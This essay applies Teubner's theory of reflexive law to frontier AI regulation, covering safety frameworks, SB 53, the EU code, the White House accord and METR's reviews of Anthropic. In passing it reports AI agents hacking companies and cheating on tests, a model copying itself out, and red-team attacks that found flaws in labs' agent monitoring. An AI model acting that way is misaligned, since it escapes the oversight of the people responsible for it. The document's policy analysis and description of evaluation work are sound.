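# Does reflexive law fit frontier AI regulation?

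## Teubner's reflexive law and the conditions it sets

Reflexive law sets the procedures, organisation and decision-making powers through which people and organisations regulate themselves, without prescribing the results. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner introduced the term in 1983 in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*. Scholars and politicians were then arguing over deregulation, and Teubner wanted an alternative to both more detailed state control and a return to the unregulated market.

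Governments have begun to ask frontier AI developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks, while leaving much of the content to the developers. This looks a good deal like the reflexive law Teubner described. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though each law defines the group differently. Their safety frameworks are policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. A framework often contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Most writers on AI do not cite Teubner, so the comparison with reflexive law is an interpretation, and it is worth making only if his conditions are applied too.

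Reflexive law is related to several other terms. Self-regulation means rules that an industry or firm makes and applies to itself without legal compulsion. In co-regulation, the state sets duties or goals and industry helps to write or apply the detailed rules. German administrative lawyers have a similar notion, "regulated self-regulation", which *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective* (Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, 2015) describes as self-organisation that serves public purposes inside a state framework. Meta-regulation is public oversight of firms' self-regulation systems, and it comes closest to Teubner's idea. Teubner adds a theory of why a state would choose to regulate this way and where that choice goes wrong.

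### Three types of law

Teubner built his theory from earlier ones. Max Weber had distinguished formal law, which marks out spheres of private freedom and does not regulate what people do within them, from substantive law, which prescribes conduct or results to reach a public goal. Substantive law grew with the welfare state. In 1978 the American scholars Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick described a further stage, "responsive law", which combined public purposes with wide participation. Teubner thought they had conflated two kinds of law, one that aims at results and one that designs institutions, and he called the second "reflexive law".

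Teubner's example is a contract dispute. Under formal law, a court checks a few general conditions, such as whether there was a "meeting of the minds", and ignores the deal's social effects. Under substantive law, the outcome matters, so legislatures and courts set terms themselves or change the ones the parties chose. Under reflexive law, the state shapes how the parties bargain. It tries to even out their power and adds mechanisms of "public responsibility" so that they take account of costs to other people. Within those limits, the parties can agree to whatever terms they like.

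Reflexive law differs from deregulation in two ways. Unlike formal law, it does not take the existing distribution of power and property as given, and the state stays involved after it has set the procedure. In a footnote, Teubner describes "external decentralization", in which the state hands a public task to a private or semi-public body, may prescribe rights of participation or ways of reaching decisions, monitors how the body behaves, and stands ready to change the arrangements again if the body is not accountable enough. Much of the model depends on this footnote, because without the monitoring and the readiness to step in, reflexive law would be hard to distinguish from self-regulation.

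### The argument from complexity

Teubner's case for reflexive law begins with doubt that lawmakers can know enough to steer a whole field towards chosen results. They would have to describe the real situation, identify the problems, define goals, select legal norms and see those norms carried out, all of which requires a model of how the field works. Teubner takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the claim that social and economic processes are too dense and contradictory for legal and bureaucratic models to capture. He draws his explanation from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who holds that modern society consists of specialised systems, including the economy, science, politics and law, and that each has become so complex internally that none can control the others.

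Teubner draws his evidence from schools and welfare systems. When legislators brought detailed programmes into them, he writes, the law either failed to work or worked but destroyed established patterns of social life. A regulator who works through procedure needs to know only enough to control other people's self-regulation, which is much less than it would need to know to plan the whole field.

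The argument from complexity applies to comprehensive planning, in which officials take responsibility for everything that happens in a field. It does not show that a legislature cannot ban one practice or fix one limit, and legislatures do both in fields they understand imperfectly. Complexity is therefore a reason to prefer procedural rules where nobody can specify the desired result in advance. The strength of that reason will vary from rule to rule, even within a single industry.

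### Unions, consumers and companies

Teubner sees reflexive structures in three areas of law, but warns that his thesis is "merely hypothetical" and needs strong empirical testing. The sociologist Erhard Blankenburg (1984) disputes each of the three examples in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*.

Collective bargaining is Teubner's most convincing example. Labour law shapes how unions and employers organise, sets the procedure for their negotiations, and widens or narrows their powers. It tries to balance the two sides and leaves the bargain to them, so it controls wages and hours only indirectly. Blankenburg objected that this reverses the history. Workers organised first, often illegally, and used strikes, slow-downs and boycotts to force management to negotiate; legislators later tried to contain the conflict. When the British government pushed through an Industrial Relations Act in the early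 1970s, the unions boycotted its procedures until the government had to withdraw it. This history does not refute Teubner, since a law can structure a contest that it did not start. But it suggests that the procedure worked because a counterweight to the employers already existed, and AI developers face no organised counterparty of that kind.

Blankenburg's example of the German labour courts is more mixed. Their founders in the 1920s meant them to be part of an "economic constitution". In practice, most cases were brought by dismissed employees and ended in a payment, so the courts did not directly prevent unjust dismissals. But they did have an indirect effect, because larger firms wrote more detailed rules for themselves to stay out of court. A defender of reflexive law could count that as a success.

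Consumer protection went less well, and Teubner calls it a "shaky example". Individual consumers cannot bargain with a manufacturer, so the idea is to create bodies that speak for them. In Germany these include Stiftung Warentest, which tests products and publishes the results, and the Verbraucherzentralen, or consumer advice centres. The law settles who may voice consumers' interests and secures their representation, but does not decide what those interests are. Blankenburg could not see what the law contributed even here. He argued that product testers get their power from publicity, and that a producer who fears a lawsuit from them mostly fears the headlines. Fair-trade law mainly obliges the testers to be careful about what they publish.

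The case nearest to AI is the law of private organisations. Teubner thought courts and regulators were reaching the limits of what they could control from outside, and he proposed that the law give organisations an internal constitution, with structures that make them sensitive to the damage they do elsewhere while pursuing their own goals. The main aim was an "effective internal control structure" that could replace outside intervention, rather than workplace democracy, with its equal power and wider participation. A safety framework with real authority over a company's decisions would be such a structure, if it worked.

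Blankenburg replied that organisations change when they feel pressure from their surroundings, and that they may respond by setting up advisory or participatory boards. Whether a board makes the organisation more responsive or only absorbs protest depends on how its members are recruited and what powers they hold. He cited critics of German school law who said that bodies meant to act as a critical conscience for schools had only deflected complaints. Teubner had no example of a company whose internal structure worked as he hoped.

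### Where the strategy fails

The trouble with consumer law led Teubner to state a limit on his own proposal. The strategy "necessarily fails", he writes, if "social asymmetries of power and information" can resist the attempt to even them out. If one side keeps its advantage despite the law's changes to organisation and procedure, the bargain or internal decision will reflect that advantage, and the correct procedure will make it look respectable. In AI, the relevant information asymmetry is between what a developer knows about its models and what regulators and the public can find out. It might in principle narrow if an assessor outside the company checked the developer's claims about risk or its compliance with its own rules.

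Where self-regulation falls short, Teubner has judges fill the gap using broad standards such as "good faith" or "public policy". He reads these standards as an instruction to the court to simulate, inside the legal system, the self-regulation that should have happened outside it, whereas lawyers usually see them as tools of state intervention. If two contracting parties could not deal with each other properly, the judge defines the purposes and duties of their contract. If a market has failed to produce decent customs, the judge writes rules of market conduct, and if politics has failed, the judge sets the standard of public policy.

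This fallback is ingenious but not very reassuring. Teubner himself concedes that the simulation can easily decay into moralising and that nobody knows whether courts have the knowledge or the procedures for it. He does not mention that working out what fair self-regulation would have produced requires a judge to have much of the understanding of the field that legislators were supposed to lack. The fallback therefore suits ordinary commercial disputes, where judges see many similar cases, better than a new and technical industry, where a court may see only one case, after the damage is done.

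### Blankenburg's objection and Teubner's later theory

The quarrel over examples reflected a broader disagreement about how law evolves. Teubner had presented reflexive law as a possible next stage in legal evolution, likely to outlast substantive law. Blankenburg saw no such sequence. He argued that new forms of law add to the old ones without replacing them, and that a shrewd legislator regulates by procedure when entering a field for the first time. Even the Prussian code of Frederick the Great, two centuries earlier, met Teubner's criteria because it left a great deal to guilds and landowners.

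He also argued that procedural statutes lead to more substantive regulation. Such a statute gives discretion to lower bodies, which use it to write detailed rules of their own. It also gives people something to contest in court, and the judgments become precedent. On his account, people respond to the growing number of rules by finding ways around them.

Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, replied that he had never claimed legalisation would stop. He expected more of it, though its quality might change. He added that not every procedural rule is reflexive, and that the question was which procedures could work on organisations the law cannot reach directly. This reply gives up most of the position Blankenburg attacked, but it leaves the main question open, because neither man had systematic evidence on which procedures change behaviour and which only add paperwork.

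In the rejoinder, Teubner also began to treat law and the fields it regulates as closed systems that can stimulate but never control one another, a view he took from biology by way of Luhmann. A company is then a black box to its regulator, who can see what goes in and what comes out but not how it works inside. Teubner advised regulators to stop trying to look inside and to learn from the pattern of their dealings with the company. This advice is reasonable where dealings are frequent and failures show up quickly, but much less useful where the failure that matters is rare and severe.

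Paterson and Teubner (2005), in *Changing Maps*, applied the later theory to safety in Britain's offshore oil industry. In the mid-1960s the government merely told companies to follow an industry code of practice. After a serious accident in 1965 exposed the weakness of that approach, an inquiry called for a statutory code with credible sanctions, and Parliament passed an Act in 1971. Officials then wrote rules under the Act on everything from the design of installations to the contents of first-aid kits. When safety problems continued, critics blamed slow rule-making and soft enforcement. Paterson and Teubner doubt that complaint's assumption that a rule travels down a chain from Parliament to the drill floor. Regulators and companies each form their own picture of how safe operations are and how safe they want them to be, and each works to close the gap it sees. Regulation succeeds when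 these separate efforts move in the same direction for a time.

The example offers evidence both for and against reflexive law. It shows why a long rulebook may change little on a rig, but it also begins with an accident at a time when companies were following their own code.

Teubner argued in the 1980s that lawmakers who ignore how a field works run into a "regulatory trilemma". According to Krimpedia's entry *Trilema regulatório*, which follows the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, law may bureaucratise the field, the field's own concerns may take over the law, or the two may fail to connect, so that the law has no effect. Teubner later placed his hopes in "linkage institutions", which were meant to make contact between law and a field more lasting (Ubilla 2024, *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms*). Luhmann, whose theory Teubner was using, remained unpersuaded. He held that nobody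 can use law as an instrument of social engineering, and that trying to do so endangers the legal system itself.

### Three conditions

The three conditions for reflexive law below are an interpretation of Teubner's 1983 article. He never listed such conditions himself and might have divided them differently.

- **Outcomes are too complex to prescribe.** If lawmakers can say what result they want and check whether they have got it, the main reason for leaving the result to others falls away.
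- **Procedure can offset unequal power and information.** This is his own limit turned round. A duty to consult or to publish is not enough by itself; the weaker side has to come away able to contest what the stronger side decides.
- **Internal structures respond to outside harm.** Teubner expected an organisation's conscience to work only if its constitution "effectively forces" it to take outside conflicts into its own decisions. The test is whether a company ever decides differently, at some cost to itself, because of the structure.

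Complexity is only a reason to try reflexive law. Its success depends on the other two conditions, and a field can easily be both too complex for lawmakers and too lopsided for procedure to work.

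## How current rules use developers' own safety frameworks

Companies have signed several frontier safety pledges at governments' invitation, but no court can enforce them. The European Union and three American states have passed statutes. Under both the pledges and the statutes, the developer writes most of its own rules, so these instruments differ mainly in who checks the developer's work and what happens if it breaks its commitments.

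| Instrument | What the developer must do | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Test models before release, protect them from theft, publish their limits | Nobody; there are none | The company and testers it picks | No penalty |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | The company | The company, and outsiders if it invites them | No penalty |
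| EU AI Act and code of practice (2025) | Limit severe risks; send a framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | The company, for four risks named in the code | The AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | The company, for risks named in the statute | State officials, who rely on reports from the company and its staff | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
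| New York's RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Much the same, with more detail and faster incident reports | The company | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (2026) | Set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside audit and a board committee | The company | An auditor it hires and its own board | No penalty |

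### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the first pledge, a set of voluntary commitments to the White House that did not involve safety frameworks. The commitments were meant to make AI products safe before release, as the Associated Press reported in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023).

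The companies made eight commitments. They would test models before release, with some outside help, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They would also publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments included no capability thresholds or monitoring mechanism. A company could release a model that it had found dangerous in testing without breaking its commitment to test.

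Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and what the company would do if a model reached them.

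The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This rule is strict on paper, and California's statute has no equivalent, but each company sets its own thresholds, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their assessments. A company could therefore keep every promise without showing a test result to any outsider.

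### The European code and the law behind it

In the EU, company-written safety frameworks have a statutory basis. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly meaning severe, large-scale ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can ask for an exemption. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and developers, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts.

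Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies have a practical reason to sign. The Commission's guidelines warn that those that don't may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accepted the code's safety and security chapter, while Meta declined.

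A signatory writes a framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For each risk, it defines tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers it will accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.

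So far the code resembles the Seoul pledge, except that a government body reads the frameworks. Other parts are more prescriptive. A signatory sets its own security goal, but it must cover at least insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Outside evaluators should examine each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release, and access that may include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Kodama and Chen give two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

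The Commission expected signatories to comply from August 2025, but its enforcement powers began only in August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

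### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework on its website. The statute lists the topics it must cover, including how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, but the company decides what to write about each. The company must then follow its framework, which makes a policy the legislature did not write legally binding. Failing to publish a framework or to comply with it can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

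*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind this approach. Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. This is close to Teubner's argument from complexity. However, Teubner expected a procedural regulator to need less knowledge, while California wants to learn enough to write better laws later.

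Several provisions help the state check on developers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover a period the public rarely sees, when a company may be using a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it.

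SB 53 also allows staff in California who work on risk to take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and it forbids the company to retaliate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties, but not to hire an outside auditor.

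New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to SB 53, except that developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and must write more detailed frameworks. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, which Ziosi and colleagues trace to California's example. Pressure on legislators has grown since. In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests should serve as "a warning shot".

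### A biological-weapons threshold under SB 53

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion is preparing to release a model above California's computing threshold. The state has already made the first decisions by setting the computing and revenue thresholds that put the company in the stricter tier, and by including biological weapons in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with such a weapon and so contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

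The company has to turn that definition into something it can test. It might write that a model crosses the threshold once it gives substantial help to a biology graduate trying to grow a known pathogen, or only once a person with no training could complete every step with its help. The second threshold is far higher, and a model could be quite dangerous without reaching it. Either threshold would satisfy the duty to describe how the company defines its thresholds, and no official has to approve the choice.

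The company also decides what it will do when a model reaches the threshold. Suppose it promises to install a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests and to have an outside laboratory test the filter before release. SB 53 itself requires neither measure, but once the company publishes the framework, it has to do both.

The company then chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. If the model crosses the threshold, the state requires a report when the company releases it, summarising the risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

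If the company releases its model before the laboratory has tested the filter, perhaps because a competitor launched first, it has broken its own framework and therefore violated the statute, even if nobody ever misuses the model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and must first find out about the missing test, which the published report or an employee might reveal. If the company claims that the test took place, it has probably committed a second violation, because the statute also forbids materially false statements about compliance.

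A court would set the fine based on the severity of the violation. It would also have to decide whether releasing one model without one promised test counts as a single violation. If it does, the maximum fine would be $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue.

The company could also have lawfully avoided the laboratory test by removing it from its framework before the release. It would then have had 30 days to publish the amended framework with a justification, so the public might have learned of the change only after the model was released.

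If someone later used the model to kill people, the company would have to report the incident. But SB 53 penalizes broken promises, false statements and missing documents, and compensation for the deaths would depend on other law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rely on a California computer-fraud statute. They are also already citing SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the incident was autonomous.

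### The White House accord

Federal policy has stayed voluntary. In August 2026 the White House and companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If it is not published, outsiders will be unable to tell what checks a vetted model has passed.

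On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describe four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

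The passages on the four layers contain no capability thresholds. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended, but the company decides what the controls should detect and how much risk is acceptable.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the administration was considering whether to turn the accord into law or regulation. The president, however, continues to oppose federal legislation. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a "self-regulation standard" but thought it left other questions of frontier governance unanswered.

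The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. In October it told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December it agreed dates with the six signatories (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they include no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the commitments remain voluntary.

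Developers are still making pledges elsewhere. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which commit them to a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

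### Proposals in Congress

Congress could give the federal arrangements legal force, and some members have drafted proposals to do so. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the consulting firm EY, its provisions for frontier developers include mandatory third-party audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The mandatory audits would go beyond SB 53. OpenAI has backed another House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Despite both proposals, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse at the end of September.

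Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version would also need a public supervisor, because without one it would be a trade association that tests models.

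### Which of these rules are reflexive

Some of these instruments fit more than one of Teubner's types. The 2023 and 2024 pledges and the Dumfries House Principles are self-regulation. Governments or charities brought the companies together, but no law sets the procedure and no outsider can make a company follow it.

The Joint Commitment is also self-regulation, although its content comes closest to what Teubner wanted for companies. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both would make up the kind of internal constitution he proposed. But the commitment has no legal backing. The task force can agree on dates and ask for reports, but has announced no consequence for a company that ignores them.

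SB 53 is the clearest case of reflexive law. California requires a developer to govern itself, lists the subjects its rules must cover and holds it to those rules. The incident reports and whistleblower protections are meant to reduce the information asymmetry that Teubner thought could defeat this strategy. Substantive law plays a small part. California names the harms that matter and forbids false statements about them, but sets no maximum level of risk. New York came close to setting a limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban.

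The European rules are partly reflexive. The code came out of co-regulation, and its company-written frameworks are reflexive. But the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe how they would do so, and the code sets a minimum for their security goals. The Commission can also order a model off the market even if the developer's own framework allows its release. That power is relevant because Teubner expected the state to monitor self-regulation and change the arrangements when they failed. California's attorney general can seek a fine when a company breaks its framework, but cannot order the company to adopt a stricter threshold.

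## What outsiders can see and check

A regulator would want to know what a frontier developer's models can do, how well its safeguards work, how it uses the models internally, and how it decides whether to go ahead. Current rules produce some information on each point, but the developer writes nearly all of it.

Regulators learn most about capabilities. The EU's AI Office can test a model itself, but the reports it receives are based on tests that the developer mostly chose, as are the reports that developers publish in California. A developer that never looked for a particular danger will have little to report about it.

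Safeguards are harder to judge from a framework's description, because someone has to attack them to learn whether they hold. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October it reported more from a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises depended on the company giving the attackers access.

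California receives quarterly summaries from large developers about their internal use of models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that an outsider who watches product launches would miss an unreleased model, even while staff were using it to build the next one.

Regulators know least about how companies make decisions. They can read the framework in which a company describes who decides, and in California an employee may tell them more. The European Commission can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for.

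### Evidence for the White House pledge

The public depends mainly on what companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this material to check whether companies had kept their 2023 pledge, which 16 had signed by July 2024. It turned the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described; leaks and press reports did not count.

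The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it, and Wang and colleagues note that the promise about model weights suited some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models. A point shows only that a company has described a practice. The study therefore measures disclosure, and its findings on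 disclosure are fairly damning. More than a year after most of these companies signed, an outsider could not tell whether the majority of them were protecting model weights at all.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they have done about each commitment. This would take little work, and it would at least let outsiders distinguish companies that had done nothing from those that had acted but not disclosed it.

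### Scores for safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to assess, because the document contains the commitments. The twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge had until February 2025 to publish theirs. That month, METR listed eight companies that had one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve later that year in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, so at least eight signatories had missed the deadline by months. California has since made publication compulsory for large developers, which may have reduced the number of signatories without a framework.

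Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard cannot explain the whole shortfall.

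The shortfall was largest in risk governance, where a company that combined the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A company could fix either problem without any advance in AI safety science.

Vague wording may matter more than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development. This wording has legal consequences under SB 53, because California can hold a company only to what its framework promises. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has followed its framework whether or not it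 pauses. The statute therefore gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since they are still learning how to measure these risks. But without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. SB 53 requires a justification, which may help, although no one has to approve it.

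The scores have limits. A company can behave better or worse than its framework, and the researchers gave credit for including a commitment without judging its quality. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper that Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, co-wrote. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry that began writing these policies only a few years ago, as the researchers more or less concede. Their criticism of the frameworks' wording is stronger, because anyone can check it against the documents. They conclude that the frameworks may currently be more useful to companies working out their own risk management than to outsiders holding those companies to account.

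### METR's October review

An assessor with access to a company's internal evidence can test claims that can't be settled from its published documents. METR has done this repeatedly with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence.

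Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a long argument that catastrophe from misalignment was unlikely. Two of the argument's eight main claims were that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says the review's conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

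METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one by Anthropic, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

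### METR's November assessment

METR had much better access for its next project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

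METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and described that judgement as substantially uncertain.

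METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, state where they depended on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it would probably not have settled the question, but it would have given other experts a basis for disagreeing with METR. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

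METR was able to report one difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

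METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The review may or may not have influenced that decision, but it appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and Anthropic had kept building models in the meantime.

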